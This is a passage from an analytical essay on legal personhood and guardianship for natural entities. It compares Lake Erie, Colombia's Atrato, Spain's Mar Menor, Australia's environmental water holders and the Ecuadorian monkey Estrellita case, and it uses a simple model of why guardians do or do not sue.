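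Drewes Farms Partnership, which grows crops in four nearby counties, sued the city the day after the vote. According to Michigan Public (2020), the farm argued that it followed the law and scientific advice on fertiliser but could never guarantee that none of its runoff would enter the lake's watershed. Ohio joined the case on the farm's side. The court suspended enforcement until the case ended, with both sides' agreement.

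*Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights*, issued by the federal judge Jack Zouhary on 27 February 2020, struck down the whole measure. Under the US Constitution, a law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. A vague law can trap people who meant no harm and let prosecutors, judges and juries apply it as they please. Courts had already rejected as too vague a Cincinnati ban on gathering on pavements in a way that annoyed passers-by, and a township's rule that ice-free water around docks must not exceed a "reasonable radius".

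Zouhary found the lake's rights even less clear. Spreading a little fertiliser, catching fish, planting corn, pulling up weeds or removing invasive species might violate them. Yet a guardian of the lake might well want people to remove invasive species. In Zouhary's view, the drafters "failed to make hard choices" between environmental protection and economic activity.

Clearer wording alone wouldn't have saved the measure, because it also overrode state law, which an Ohio city can't do for a lake that borders four states and two countries. Zouhary suggested that Toledo could probably pass a valid law with careful drafting, and gave the example of Madison, Wisconsin, which restricted phosphorus fertilisers in 2004 and won the lawsuit that followed. But Madison's rule applied only inside the city. Most of the phosphorus that feeds algae in western Lake Erie comes from farmland well outside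 Toledo, so a similar rule in Toledo, though lawful, would have done little for the lake.

Ecuador's rights of nature are about as vague as Toledo's, yet judges have enforced them for years. One reason is that they are in the constitution, so no court can strike them down as unconstitutional. Another is that claimants mostly use them against public authorities, and judges usually respond by ordering repairs or stopping a project. The Los Cedros judges could decide what the right meant for one forest without fining anyone who had misunderstood it. Guim and Livermore think Ecuador's courts have reached largely arbitrary results, but their article came out in the same month as the Los Cedros ruling and so doesn't cover it.

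Vague wording therefore does less harm in an instruction to a guardian or judge than in a prohibition that strangers must obey. This difference matters for new proposals. *Is the Detroit River alive?* (Fornes, 2026) reports that campaigners are exploring legal personhood for the Detroit River, which flows into Lake Erie.

### A purpose instead of a beneficiary

Trust law dealt with a similar problem long before anyone proposed rights for rivers. In 1804 the English judge Sir William Grant refused to uphold a trust in a will that left property to the Bishop of Durham for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" the bishop approved of. No beneficiary could enforce the trust, and its purpose was so vague that a court couldn't tell whether the bishop was carrying it out.

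Charitable trusts are the main exception to the rule that a trust must have a person as its beneficiary. A trust to maintain a lighthouse has no particular beneficiary, but the Attorney General can enforce it. English courts have also tolerated a few trusts for graves and for particular animals, and many American states allow other purpose trusts if somebody can enforce them.

The trustees of a lighthouse can compare two quotes for a new lamp without knowing what is good for a lighthouse, and a court can tell if they have spent the money on something else. A river's guardian can work in the same way if the purpose is specific enough. "Restore the native fish to half their 1959 numbers" would be, but "Help the river to flourish" may be too vague for a court to enforce.

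Purposes can go out of date, and courts have a remedy for that as well. One man left money to the campaign against slavery, which the country abolished after his death. In 1867 a Massachusetts court redirected the money to help formerly enslaved people. A river's purpose would need a similar procedure if, for instance, the native fish died out.

A guardian can therefore carry out a written purpose even if the ward has no interests of its own. This lack matters when someone thinks the purpose is wrong. If a parent's written instructions are bad for a child, a guardian can ask a court to depart from them, and the judge can look at how the child is doing. If Parliament tells a river's guardian to protect the trout, people can object on behalf of the native fish, the anglers or an iwi, but no further fact about the river's own good can settle the dispute.

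Lawmakers therefore have a strong reason to choose the purpose openly, after hearing from the people who live with the river. A guardian told only to help the river flourish has to make that choice alone, and can claim that the river needs either the trout or the native fish.

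## Choosing, paying and checking guardians

A clear purpose helps a river only if its guardian acts on it. Suppose a guardian has three weeks to object to a new sewage outfall and misses the deadline. An adult whose lawyer did this could complain and hire someone else. A child can't, but relatives may notice a problem, and the child may sue the guardian years later. A river can't notice the mistake, complain or dismiss its guardian.

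The state of the river is also poor evidence of neglect, because fish can die in a dry summer and multiply in a wet one regardless of how well the guardian does the job. Other people therefore have to watch the guardian on the river's behalf, and they may have their own reasons to ignore neglect.

### What makes a river's rights usable

O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones (2018), in *Creating legal rights for rivers*, compared the arrangements for the Whanganui and the Ganges with an Australian public body that holds water for the environment. They argue that legal rights are worth having only if someone can enforce them, which takes three things:

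- Somebody must have standing to act for the river.
- That person or body needs time, money and expertise.
- Both the representative and the source of the money need some independence from government, along with enough real power to take unpopular action.

Te Pou Tupua did well on this test because Parliament had given it a separate office and funding. The officials named for the Ganges did badly because they had conflicts of interest, no extra money and no organisation of their own. Each had the duty added to an existing job. O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones were writing soon after both arrangements began, so they were judging how the arrangements were designed rather than how they had worked.

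Their conditions also help explain Los Cedros, which Ecuador's Constitutional Court decided three years later. The municipality that sued had its own budget and did not answer to the ministry it was suing. But nothing in Ecuador's constitution guarantees that the next forest will have a similarly independent municipality nearby.

O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones add that legislatures create river rights slowly but effectively, while judges can create them quickly and other judges can undermine them just as quickly. This describes the Ganges well but Colombia less well, because Colombia's ruling came from the Constitutional Court and no higher court could suspend it.

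### The Atrato: a ministry and the people who sued it

The Atrato River runs 750 kilometres through Chocó, a rainforest region in western Colombia where 87 percent of the people are of African descent and 10 percent are Indigenous. From the late 1990s, illegal miners dug up the riverbed for gold with heavy machinery and used mercury to separate the metal. Codechocó, the regional environmental authority, estimated that about 200 mining sites and 54 dredges were operating in 2013. Many people drank the water. The claimants cited official reports that in 2013 three children in two Indigenous communities had died and 64 had fallen ill from drinking it.

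In January 2015 Tierra Digna, a legal campaign group representing several organisations of river communities, sued the president's office and many ministries and local authorities for failing to act. It used a *tutela*, a fast lawsuit for protecting fundamental rights, to seek protection of the communities' own rights to life, health, water, food, culture and territory. The Corte Constitucional's *T-622 de 2016* (2016) granted that protection and also recognised the river itself as a holder of rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration.

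The court gave the river two guardians, one from the government and one from the communities that had sued. In July 2017 the president chose the environment ministry as the government's guardian. This was an awkward choice because the ministry had been a defendant and had asked the court to reject the claim, arguing that it did not issue environmental licences and had no control over the events in question.

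The communities filled their half with a group of 14 people from their own organisations. In 2018 the ministry formally recognised a joint Commission of Guardians, which represents the river and guides compliance with the ruling.

Pairing the two sides has a clear advantage over the Ganges arrangement. Stone worried that nobody would have a selfish reason to supervise nature's guardians, but people who drink from the Atrato and fish in it have a strong reason to watch the ministry. However, they are not neutral, since some of them pan for gold by traditional methods. They also take greater risks than civil servants because armed groups operate in the region.

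The court also told three state watchdogs to monitor compliance: the inspector general, the comptroller and the ombudsman. Their first review was the Procuraduría General de la Nación's *Primer Informe de seguimiento a las órdenes emitidas por la Corte Constitucional* (2017). The second, by the Comité de Seguimiento (2018), set out five tasks, two of which were to get the monitoring committee itself and its panel of experts working.

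Progress on the river was also slow. The court had given the ministries and other authorities a year to design and start a clean-up plan. The fifth review, by the Comité de Seguimiento (2020), includes comments by the UN's human rights staff on the environmental plan from February 2020, more than three years after the ruling. It also includes a progress report from the community guardians themselves, so the reviewers did not have to rely on the ministry's account. In a separate order in December 2020, Rama Judicial's *Auto de verificación de cumplimiento No. 004* (2020), a judge examined the ministry's work as the river's legal representative.

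Illegal mining has continued, and some researchers object to how the state is complying. The court had based the river's rights on a "biocultural" approach, which treats an ecosystem's health and the way of life of the people in it as inseparable. In *Cooptación del enfoque biocultural y de los derechos bioculturales*, Nemogá Soto, Amaris Álvarez and Lizarazo Cortés (2026) say this approach has been co-opted as the state complies. They note that most conservation policies try to repair ecosystems without considering how local people live.

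Other Colombian courts have since recognised more rivers, including the Cauca and the Magdalena, each with its own orders and guardians. A bill that reached Congress in mid-2026, PL 140-2026, would turn these court decisions into a national framework for protecting, restoring and governing rivers, according to International Rivers' *Environmental and Social Organizations Welcome the Introduction of Colombia’s River Rights Bill* (2026). A statute could settle guardians' budgets and terms of office for every river. It could also weaken arrangements that communities won in court, so its value depends on who drafts the rules on guardians.

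### The Mar Menor: three bodies and an open door

The Mar Menor is a shallow saltwater lagoon of 135 square kilometres in Murcia, south-eastern Spain. Fertiliser from surrounding farmland feeds algae, which in 2016 turned the water into what people called "green soup". In October 2019 more than 55,000 people marched in Cartagena to demand action. Campaigners then put a bill before parliament through a procedure open to citizens. Parliament passed it as *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre*, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2022). Grodira and Siyez (2026), in *El Mar Menor y sus derechos*, call the lagoon the first ecosystem in Europe to receive rights.

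The legal person consists of the lagoon and its 1,600-square-kilometre basin, including the farmland that pollutes it. Three bodies, together called the Tutoría, represent it:

- The Committee of Representatives proposes measures and watches over the lagoon's rights. It has 13 members: three from the central government, three from the regional government and seven citizens.
- The Monitoring Commission, whose 19 members have the title of guardians, reports on compliance and picks the citizens for the committee. Eight town councils appoint one member each. Business, trade unions, fishing, farming, environmental and other groups appoint the rest.
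- The Scientific Committee chooses indicators of the lagoon's health and assesses it every year. Universities and research bodies appoint its members.

The government set out the details more than two years later, in BOE's *Real Decreto 90/2025, de 11 de febrero* (2025). The members receive no pay. The Tutoría can hire staff, but its funding must come from grants, donations and its own earnings.

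A decision by the Committee of Representatives needs a majority that includes at least four citizens and all three members from one of the two governments. The seven citizens therefore can't decide anything alone. One central and one regional official can together veto a proposal, even if the other 11 members vote for it. The other two bodies might still get round such a veto, because the presidents of all three bodies jointly represent the lagoon and decide by majority.

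Under Article 6 of the 2022 law, any person or organisation can also go to court in the lagoon's name. Claimants who win recover all their costs, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. The Mar Menor thus has both an appointed guardian, the Tutoría, as Stone wanted, and open standing, as in Ecuador.

### The challenge in the Constitutional Court

Fifty-two members of parliament from Vox, a party of the far right, challenged the law. The judges upheld all of it by seven votes to five in the Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 142/2024, de 20 de noviembre de 2024* (2024). Vox had put forward four grounds:

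| Vox's objection | The majority's answer |
|---|---|
| The central government may set only basic environmental rules for the whole country, not rules for one lagoon | It can protect a single exceptional place, as it does with national parks |
| Rights for a lagoon put it on a level with human beings and offend human dignity | Legal personality differs from human personality, and a dignified life depends on healthy surroundings |
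| The lagoon's rights are vague, and the law repeals every conflicting rule without listing any | The complaint about vagueness is hypothetical until someone applies the rights, and general repeal clauses are common |
| The law threatens people with penalties without defining the offences | It creates no offences and only refers to penalties in existing laws |

The majority described Article 6 as a kind of "universal general power of attorney" for acting in the lagoon's interest.

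The five dissenting judges thought the environment deserves protection because people depend on it, and that Spain could have made the lagoon a national park. They found the lagoon's rights so vague that farmers with lawful businesses couldn't tell whether they were now breaking the law. Judge Zouhary had struck down the rights Toledo gave Lake Erie for much the same reason. The Spanish majority instead left the problem to the first court that has to apply the lagoon's rights.

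The dissenters also warned that giving rights to rivers and gullies might hinder flood defences. They wrote this roughly three weeks after floods killed more than 200 people in eastern Spain, which may explain their strong wording. But the majority had said plainly that protecting ecosystems doesn't rule out human intervention, and that the authorities must weigh environmental, social and economic needs.

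Their best point was that Parliament never specified whether the lagoon is a public or private body, which determines the rules on its contracts, accounts and staff. The government's lawyer had told the court that the lagoon was obviously public, but less than three months after the ruling, the government's decree put the Tutoría under private law. According to *La constitucionalidad del mar menor como persona jurídica* (2025), the Council of State, which advises the government on decrees, had warned against issuing detailed rules until the lagoon's status was settled.

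### The Tutoría at work

In September 2026 the People's Party, which governs Murcia, was pushing to reform the region's own law on the lagoon. Calvo and Almagro (2026), in *El PP debate rebajar las sanciones del Mar Menor*, report that the reform would lower penalties for polluters, although the party insisted that whatever was forbidden would stay forbidden. On 1 October the Committee of Representatives restated its opposition to the reform, according to El Latido's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones* (2026). Under the voting rule, all three members from one government, presumably the central government, must have agreed to this.

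At the same meeting, the committee again asked the authorities how they were managing water and applying protective measures. A guardian that has to keep asking for such basic information is in a weak position to enforce anything.

The guardian also has no control over most of the money. Piñero (2026) reports in *Mar Menor* that by December 2026 the central government had spent a quarter of the €675 million it planned for the lagoon, and that an independent evaluation had only just started.

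### Five arrangements side by side

| | Whanganui | Ecuador | Ganges and Yamuna (suspended) | Atrato | Mar Menor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | Iwi and Crown nominate one member each | None | High Court named three officials by post | President chooses one side, communities the other | Governments, town councils, local groups and research bodies |
| **Mandate** | The river's interests and four values | None for claimants; judges apply the constitution | Protect the rivers and promote their health | Defend the river's rights and guide compliance | Propose measures and watch over the lagoon's rights |
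| **Money** | NZ$30 million fund and NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years | None | None | Public budgets, no fund of its own | Grants, donations and earnings; members unpaid |
| **Who can sue in its name** | Only Te Pou Tupua | Anyone | Advocate general | The guardians | The Tutoría or anyone else |
| **Reporting** | Yearly public report and outside audit | Only if a court orders it | No rule | Three state watchdogs and the courts | Approves its own accounts; scientists assess the lagoon yearly |
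| **Removal** | Both nominators must agree | Nobody to remove | No rule; whoever holds the post serves | Each side presumably replaces its own | End of term, resignation or loss of post |

None of the five has a simple way for an outsider to get a guardian who does nothing removed. New Zealand's rule protects members of Te Pou Tupua from removal by a minister who dislikes a lawsuit, but it also keeps an inactive member in place as long as one nominator is satisfied.

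### When a guardian goes to court

A small model helps to separate the reasons why a guardian may fail to act. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A guardian sues when

a·p·V + r > c

Here V is what the ward gains from winning, p is the chance of winning, and a is the weight the guardian gives to the ward's gain. The guardian's own gain or loss from suing is r, which includes praise, threats or a ruined career, and c is the cost of the case.

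Suppose winning a lawsuit is worth V = 10 to the ward, the probability of winning is p = 0.3, and the lawsuit costs c = 0.5. The lawsuit is worth bringing for the ward, because its expected gain of 0.3 × 10 = 3 is well above the cost.

| Who decides | a | r | a·p·V + r | Sues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A devoted guardian with nothing to fear | 1 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| An equally devoted official whose career would suffer | 1 | −3 | 0 | No |
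| A guardian who barely cares | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | No |
| An outsider who wants publicity | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The official cares about the river as much as the devoted guardian does, so appointing people of good character wouldn't solve the problem. The outsider in the last row would sue even if winning didn't help the river, which is the main worry about open standing.

The model leaves out a lot, including settlements and the advice guardians give before anything reaches a court. It also treats V as a known number, although for a river V depends on the purpose lawmakers have chosen.

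### Two appointers

Dividing the appointments mainly changes r. A guardian whom a minister alone can dismiss risks a lot by suing the government. If the minister needs the iwi's consent to dismiss the guardian, the official's −3 might shrink to −1. The left side would then be 2, and the guardian would sue. Three-year terms restore some of the pressure, because a member may want to be reappointed.

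A second appointer helps much less if both guardians must agree before they act. Suppose the iwi's nominee has nothing to fear and the Crown's nominee has an r of −3. They don't sue, because the more frightened guardian can block the suit. Under the settlement, the members of Te Pou Tupua are expected to decide by agreement, so they are in this position.

Spain's rule is better in this respect, because the citizens on the committee need the support of only one government. This probably let them oppose Murcia's reform. The rule would help less if both governments were to blame for pollution. That is a real possibility in the Mar Menor, because the central government manages the rivers and groundwater and the region regulates farming.

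### Open standing as a backstop

If only an official guardian can sue, nobody can step in when that guardian fails to act. Letting outsiders sue too helps most for places that are already famous. If 20 outsiders each have an independent 10 percent chance of caring enough to sue, the chance that at least one does is about 88 percent. For a remote forest that only two people know well, the chance is 19 percent.

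Spain also lowers the cost of stepping in by refunding claimants who win. A claimant who spends 0.5 and has a 0.3 chance of getting it back expects to lose 0.35. Someone with an a of 0.15 values the case at 0.45, and so would step in with the refund but not without it. The sentence that grants the refund also grants exemptions from court costs and from the bonds that judges can require for temporary orders, but it is unclear whether claimants who lose get either exemption. Exempting only winners from bonds would make little sense, because judges require bonds before the case is decided.

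Company law has a useful way to control outsiders who only want publicity. In the United States, a shareholder who wants to sue on a company's behalf usually has to ask the directors to do it first. A similar rule could require an outsider to ask the river's guardian first, and to go ahead only if the guardian refuses without a good reason or has a conflict of interest. This would fit New Zealand's arrangement fairly easily, since nobody can now act in the river's name if Te Pou Tupua won't.

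### Outside audit

Audits can penalize guardians who wrongly fail to sue. If an auditor has a 20 percent chance of catching such a guardian, who would then lose 3, the expected penalty is 0.6. That is just enough to make suing the better choice for the official in the table, who would otherwise be 0.5 better off not suing.

A financial audit can miss neglect, because a guardian who never objects to anything can still have perfect accounts. New Zealand's Auditor-General can tell whether Te Pou Tupua spent its money properly, but to catch neglect, an auditor also needs a record of the threats the guardian knew about and the reasons for not acting on them.

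Colombia's watchdogs come closer, because they review the court's orders one by one, and Colombian judges can fine or briefly jail officials who disobey a *tutela* ruling. Even so, the clean-up plan was late and the mining continued. An auditor can press a ministry to produce a plan much more easily than it can remove armed miners from a river.

### Ring-fenced money

A fund that nobody can divert to other uses lowers c. This matters most for people who care but can't afford a case, such as the unpaid members of the Tutoría. It does little for the frightened official, because the left side of the inequality is 0 and doesn't exceed c even if the lawsuit costs nothing.

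Money can also pay for better evidence. If good scientists raise the chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4, the official's total rises to 1 and the case goes ahead. So a guardian's budget should cover monitoring and expert advice as well as lawyers.

The Tutoría may accept public grants, but a guardian that depends on yearly grants from a ministry has a reason not to sue that ministry. The Crown's promise of 20 years of payments for the Whanganui is much safer, although the payments are for running costs and would cover little of the cost of a long lawsuit.

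For the Ganges officials, a budget alone would have done little, because it would have left their conflicts of interest in place.

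## Holding and trading a measured share: environmental water in Australia

In Australia's Murray-Darling Basin, two public bodies hold measured quantities of water for rivers and wetlands, much as cotton growers and towns hold theirs. These bodies can store, release or sell the water. Elsewhere, a river's guardian may hold no water, even with a generous budget. Te Awa Tupua owns much of its bed but not its water, and claimants in Ecuador mostly use nature's rights to stop or repair harm.

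Australia's environmental water is the closest working example of a share held for something that can't use a market itself. A share here means a defined portion of a divided resource, held by one claimant against all others.

### Owning water in the Basin

The Murray-Darling Basin covers about a million square kilometres of south-eastern Australia. Governments there limit how much water people may take and divide most of it into entitlements. A water entitlement is a lasting right to a share of the water available in one river system. Each year, officials credit the owner's account with an amount of water, called an allocation, that depends on how much is available.

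Suppose a farmer has an entitlement of 100 megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres). If the dams are low and officials announce a 60 percent allocation, the farmer can use 60 megalitres that year. Owners of high-reliability entitlements receive their water before owners of low-reliability ones. An owner can sell one year's allocation or the entitlement itself, usually without selling any land. Ricardo's *Water Markets Report* (2025) gives average allocation prices in the southern Basin of A$115 to A$177 a megalitre in 2024-25, depending on the area.

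Rivers also get water that nobody owns, because rules require dam operators to let some through. Governments can suspend these rules in a drought, as New South Wales did in the 2000s. Water held under an entitlement is safer because officials credit it the same way as a farmer's, though it shrinks in a dry year along with everyone else's.

### The two holders

The Commonwealth Environmental Water Holder is a single public servant, currently Simon Banks, whose staff come from the environment department. Australia's federal government owns the water entitlements, and Banks manages them on its behalf. The Victorian Environmental Water Holder, by contrast, is a legal person in its own right. O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones compared it with the guardians of the Whanganui and the Ganges.

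| | Commonwealth holder | Victorian holder |
|---|---|---|
| **Created by** | Water Act 2007 | A 2010 amendment to Victoria's Water Act 1989 |
| **Who decides** | One official | A commission |
| **Purpose** | Protect or restore the Basin's environmental assets, in line with international agreements | Improve the environmental values of rivers and wetlands, including biodiversity, ecological functioning and water quality |
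| **Minister's control** | Can make general trading rules but can't order a purchase or sale | Can make general rules but can't direct a particular use of water |

The Commonwealth holder is only partly independent of ministers. The Act bars them from directing its water purchases and sales but doesn't mention releases, so a minister could apparently tell Banks which wetland to water, within the limits of the Basin's environmental watering plan. The holder would have to disclose the order in an annual report to Parliament.

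The Commonwealth's holdings amount to about 6.5 percent of the water that flows into the Basin in an average year, Banks told Shepparton News. In the southern Basin they yield an average of roughly 1,623 gigalitres a year, according to the South Australian Government's *Watering amounts and entitlements*, using August 2024 figures. The Victorian Water Register's *Owners who hold more than 2% of high reliability water shares* shows that the Commonwealth owned 28.1 percent of northern Victoria's high-reliability water in July 2024, while the next largest owner had 3.5 percent.

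### When a holder may sell

New Zealand's Parliament made the bed of the Whanganui River almost impossible to sell. A similar ban would work badly for water, because a holder with more water than its rivers can use this year may lose the surplus. Australia's Parliament therefore allowed the Commonwealth Environmental Water Holder to sell water, but only in two situations.

In the first case, the rivers don't need the water that year, and the holder either can't carry it over or would probably receive a smaller allocation if it did. In the second case, the holder spends the proceeds in a permitted way and reasonably believes this will help its holdings achieve more. Money from selling a year's allocation can buy other water or pay for environmental projects, such as fishways that let fish get past a weir. It can go to projects only if the latest published figures don't show that people in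 the area took more water than the legal limit.

Under this second rule, the holder can spend money from selling an entitlement only on more water. It therefore can't sell a permanent asset to fund a few years of projects, much as some charities may spend the income from an endowment but not the capital. It also can't count its ordinary water charges as an environmental project. It pays the same charges as other owners, and Banks (2026) commented on draft prices to the New South Wales regulator in *IPART Prices for WaterNSW regional and rural bulk water*, as any large customer might.

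The Commonwealth Environmental Water Holder's *Trade rules and legislation* adds that the holder must announce every sale in advance, run it competitively with a price limit, and report on it afterwards. Country News' *Environmental water fails to sell* describes a tender for 8 gigalitres from the Goulburn River in Victoria. Prices had fallen from about A$35 a megalitre in January to between A$15 and A$17 in February, and the holder had set a minimum of A$21. None of the 27 bids reached the minimum, which kept the holder from selling too cheaply and left the water available for the Goulburn and the Murray downstream.

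### The 2024-25 season in Victoria

In July 2024 the Commonwealth owned 324 gigalitres of high-reliability entitlements in the Goulburn system, so every ten percentage points of allocation credited it with about 32 gigalitres.

Before each season, regional water managers propose what to do at each river and wetland in a drought, dry, average or wet year. The Victorian holder combines their proposals into one plan, and its commission authorises releases as the weather becomes clearer. In the Thomson River, for example, managers briefly raise the flow in autumn to prompt the Australian grayling, a threatened fish, to swim downstream and spawn.

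Parts of western and central Victoria had their driest start to a year on record in 2025, but the dams still had water from earlier wet years. The Victorian Environmental Water Holder delivered 948 gigalitres, including water from the Commonwealth and another programme, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25*. That water supplied 161 planned waterings across 168 wetlands and stretches of river. Another 28 planned waterings took place without water held for the environment, for instance when water ordered by farmers passed through on its way to them.

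Owners can generally leave unused water in the dam for the next season. In northern Victoria they lose 5 percent of it to evaporation and can lose more if the dam spills. The amount an owner can carry over depends on the size of its entitlements. The Victorian holder had more carryover capacity than it needed and leased out 20 gigalitres.

The Victorian Environmental Water Holder also offered up to 45 gigalitres of allocation for sale and sold about 35. At that year's average prices for the southern Basin, the sales would have brought in roughly A$4 million to A$6 million. When it sold water the year before, it listed river works, research and support for Aboriginal self-determination among the uses of the money (Victorian Environmental Water Holder, 2024).

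The holder sold the water after deciding that its rivers had enough. An outsider would find that judgment hard to check, since a river can nearly always use more water and the benefit of keeping some for a later drought is uncertain. But the sale leaves a public record of volumes, which gives auditors more evidence than they have when a guardian says nothing about a sewage outfall.

### Does the water help?

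Since 2014 the Commonwealth holder has paid scientists to monitor a fixed set of river areas, including parts of the Goulburn, Lachlan and Murrumbidgee. Each year the scientists measure fish, plants and water quality there. To estimate what the environmental releases added, they also model how much water each river would have carried without them.

This design is good at showing what happens soon after a release. In the Goulburn, scientists caught drifting eggs in nets and found that golden perch spawned during spring pulses of water, including pulses released for that purpose. They found few young perch there afterwards, though some eggs may have drifted down to the Murray. The design is much weaker at showing whether the programme has increased the number of fish in the Basin, because there is no similar set of rivers that went without the water.

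The broader assessments are favourable. Country News' *Basin plan faces funding and climate challenges* reports that an official evaluation in 2025 and an audit of the rivers found significant benefits and improving conditions across the system. However, the Murray-Darling Basin Authority produced the evaluation and is also responsible for the plan. Bad years still happen. In March 2023 an estimated 20 to 30 million fish died in the Darling River at Menindee when the water ran out of oxygen after a flood.

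### How much is enough

In 2010 the Authority published a guide suggesting that the environment needed another 3,000 to 7,600 gigalitres a year. The plan that became law in 2012 set the figure at 2,750 gigalitres, with a further 450 to follow. A South Australian royal commission concluded in 2019 that the Authority had let politics influence the number when the law required it to use the best available science.

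Governments then reduced the target by 605 gigalitres in return for engineering projects that were supposed to achieve the same results with less water. Beef Central's *Victorian Farmers call for Govt to rule out further water buybacks* (2026) reports that the Authority's draft assessment in October 2026 found these projects 265 gigalitres short. The shortfall shows that a promise of equivalent results is much harder to verify than an entitlement.

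A holder can also own water but be unable to use it well. Many wetlands fill only when a river overflows, and the Commonwealth holder can't flood private land without the owner's consent. Other users may also pump out the water it releases. For years, irrigators on the Barwon-Darling could legally pump some of the water the Commonwealth had meant to leave in the river. Inside Water's *Environmental water flows support northern Basin rivers in summer* reports that managers now protect this water as it flows downstream.

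### Buybacks and rural towns

The government gets most of its environmental water by buying entitlements from farmers who choose to sell, or by paying for more efficient irrigation and keeping part of the water saved. Parliament capped the purchases, known as buybacks, at 1,500 gigalitres in 2015 and removed the cap in 2023.

*Cotton Australia sounds alarm over 45 GL water buyback* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the government expects to have recovered more than 400 of the additional 450 gigalitres by the end of 2026 and plans to buy the last 45. Cotton growers told Kelly that a megalitre produces cotton worth about A$1,000. If all 45 gigalitres would otherwise have grown cotton, farmers would lose about A$45 million in sales a year. That figure overstates their loss, because they would avoid the costs of growing the cotton and the sellers receive a price they accepted.

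The people who lose most when a farmer sells water and stops irrigating may not own any water themselves. The local mechanic loses business and the mill workers lose work, but they get none of the money from the sale. Like the stream in Stone's example, the town isn't a party to the deal that harms it.

Leyonhjelm (2026), in *More water does not make a better environment*, points out that the food company SunRice laid off 78 mill workers in August 2026 after the smallest rice harvest in six years, although there had been no drought. Buybacks probably contributed, since they leave less water for farmers to bid for. But rice growers also compete for water with almond growers, who can pay more and have to water their trees every year. The layoffs alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

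The conservative opposition wants to ban further buybacks and build dams (Crosby 2026, *Coalition water taskforce targets Basin buybacks*). Politicians therefore have far more control over how much water the environmental water holder gets than over how it uses it.

### More power, less protection

Erin O'Donnell thinks the powers of environmental water holders may themselves reduce public support for rivers. She treats these bodies as a form of indirect legal personhood, because they let the environment own water and enter contracts without making a river a legal person. In an essay on her book *Legal Rights for Rivers*, O'Donnell (2018) asks whether legal rights turn rivers into people's partners or their competitors.

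People used to support protecting rivers partly because rivers couldn't protect themselves. Once a river has a representative with water to sell and a right to sue, other users may see it as a rival that can look after itself, and so see less reason to accept strict rules or more public spending on its behalf. O'Donnell (2026) calls this a paradox of "more power, less protection". Her book contrasts Australia, where the environment became "just another user", with the western United States, where organisations that acquire water for rivers have presented themselves as farmers' partners.

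The worry is plausible, and it fits well with the Commonwealth holder's own assurance that it follows the same rules and pays the same fees as everyone else. But the comparison with America doesn't separate the effect of the legal form from that of the amount of water. The American organisations have mostly made small deals with individual farmers, while Australia's government acquired more than a quarter of the most reliable water in northern Victoria. Farmers would probably have resented losing that much water whoever held it. In 2010 protesters in the irrigation town of Griffith burned copies of the Authority's guide, which was about how much less water they could take, not who would own it.

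A second reply is that a river with its own water depends less on goodwill. When Parliament capped buybacks in 2015, the holder kept everything it had and continued to receive allocations. Losing support is therefore a bigger threat to a river that still needs more water than to one that has enough, unless Parliament becomes hostile enough to change the law.

The Victorian holder also tries to build public support. In 2024-25 its partners consulted more than 250 organisations and individuals, and 28 of the proposed waterings were meant to benefit recreation or local business as well as wildlife. This should help with O'Donnell's problem, although a holder that wants to be popular may water a lake used for boating before a more important swamp that nobody visits.

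### Water without personhood

None of these rivers is a legal person. The Yarra, which runs through Melbourne, comes closest. In 2017 Victoria's Parliament recognised it as a single living entity and created a council to speak for it, but did not make the river a legal person. O'Donnell describes the council's role in managing water as minimal. The Victorian holder has a 17-gigalitre entitlement for the Yarra but doesn't claim to speak for the river.

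The Whanganui has an office that can go to court in its name but can't release any water. In Australia, the Victorian holder has water for the Yarra, but if it sold that water for a bad reason, nobody could sue on the river's behalf. An environmental group might challenge the sale, but it would first have to show its own standing, which the Sierra Club failed to do when it sued over Mineral King.

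## Guardians for animals

A dog has a point of view from which things go well or badly, which Kurki found that rivers lack. Researchers can measure some of how well a dog is doing, and its guardian can at least try it in a new kennel and see whether it eats and sleeps, whereas nobody can learn from the Yarra whether a sale of its water was a good deal.

In 2001 the biologist Georgia Mason and colleagues published an experiment on 16 farmed mink, which could push through weighted doors to reach extras including a pool, toys and a raised platform. As the doors got heavier, the mink worked hardest for the pool. When they were locked out of it for a day, the mink's stress hormones rose about as much as when they went without food. A mink's guardian could use this evidence to tell a judge that a cage without a pool harms the mink, without relying on anyone's idea of flourishing.

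Animals have interests and preferences, so the standards for human wards, best interests and substituted judgment, can apply to them. But an animal may want things that are bad for it. A dog, for example, will eat chocolate that poisons it and resist treatment that could save it. The guardian still has to weigh the animal's preferences against its health, as a parent does for a child.

Animals also raise problems that a single river doesn't, because there are so many of them, they cross borders, and some eat others. Courts have mostly dealt with the simplest situation, in which people hold one or a few animals in a known place.

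### Estrellita

Ana Burbano, a librarian in the Ecuadorian city of Ambato, kept a woolly monkey called Estrellita at home for 18 years, from the age of one month. In September 2019, after an anonymous complaint, officials and police took Estrellita to a zoo, where she died within a month. Nobody told Burbano about the death, and that December she petitioned for habeas corpus, a remedy by which a judge can free someone held unlawfully. She asked for a licence to keep the monkey and "the immediate delivery of Estrellita to my home".

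The lower courts turned her down, but the Constitutional Court selected the case for review. In January 2022 it ruled, by seven votes to two, that the monkey's treatment had violated the rights of nature. Until then, according to *Estrellita the Woolly Monkey and the Ecuadorian Constitutional Court* (Montes Franceschini and Stilt, 2023), these rights had covered animals only as species.

Judge Teresa Nuques Martínez, who had dissented in Los Cedros, wrote the ruling, *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022). She set out two principles for applying the rights of nature to individual animals. Under the first, an animal's rights depend on its species. A condor's right to food, for example, differs from a river dolphin's because condors eat carrion and river dolphins eat mainly fish. Under the second, judges must respect how species interact, so a predator that kills its prey violates no right,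 people may eat animals, and officials may eliminate invasive species.

The case also shows how hard it is to find someone suitable to speak for an animal. Burbano called herself Estrellita's mother, but a vet had found the monkey malnourished, with worn teeth and patches of missing hair. Burbano also asked for the monkey to be returned to a house, which the majority described as another form of captivity. The majority held that judges must protect an animal's rights as its own, whatever the "claims, desires or intentions of third parties".

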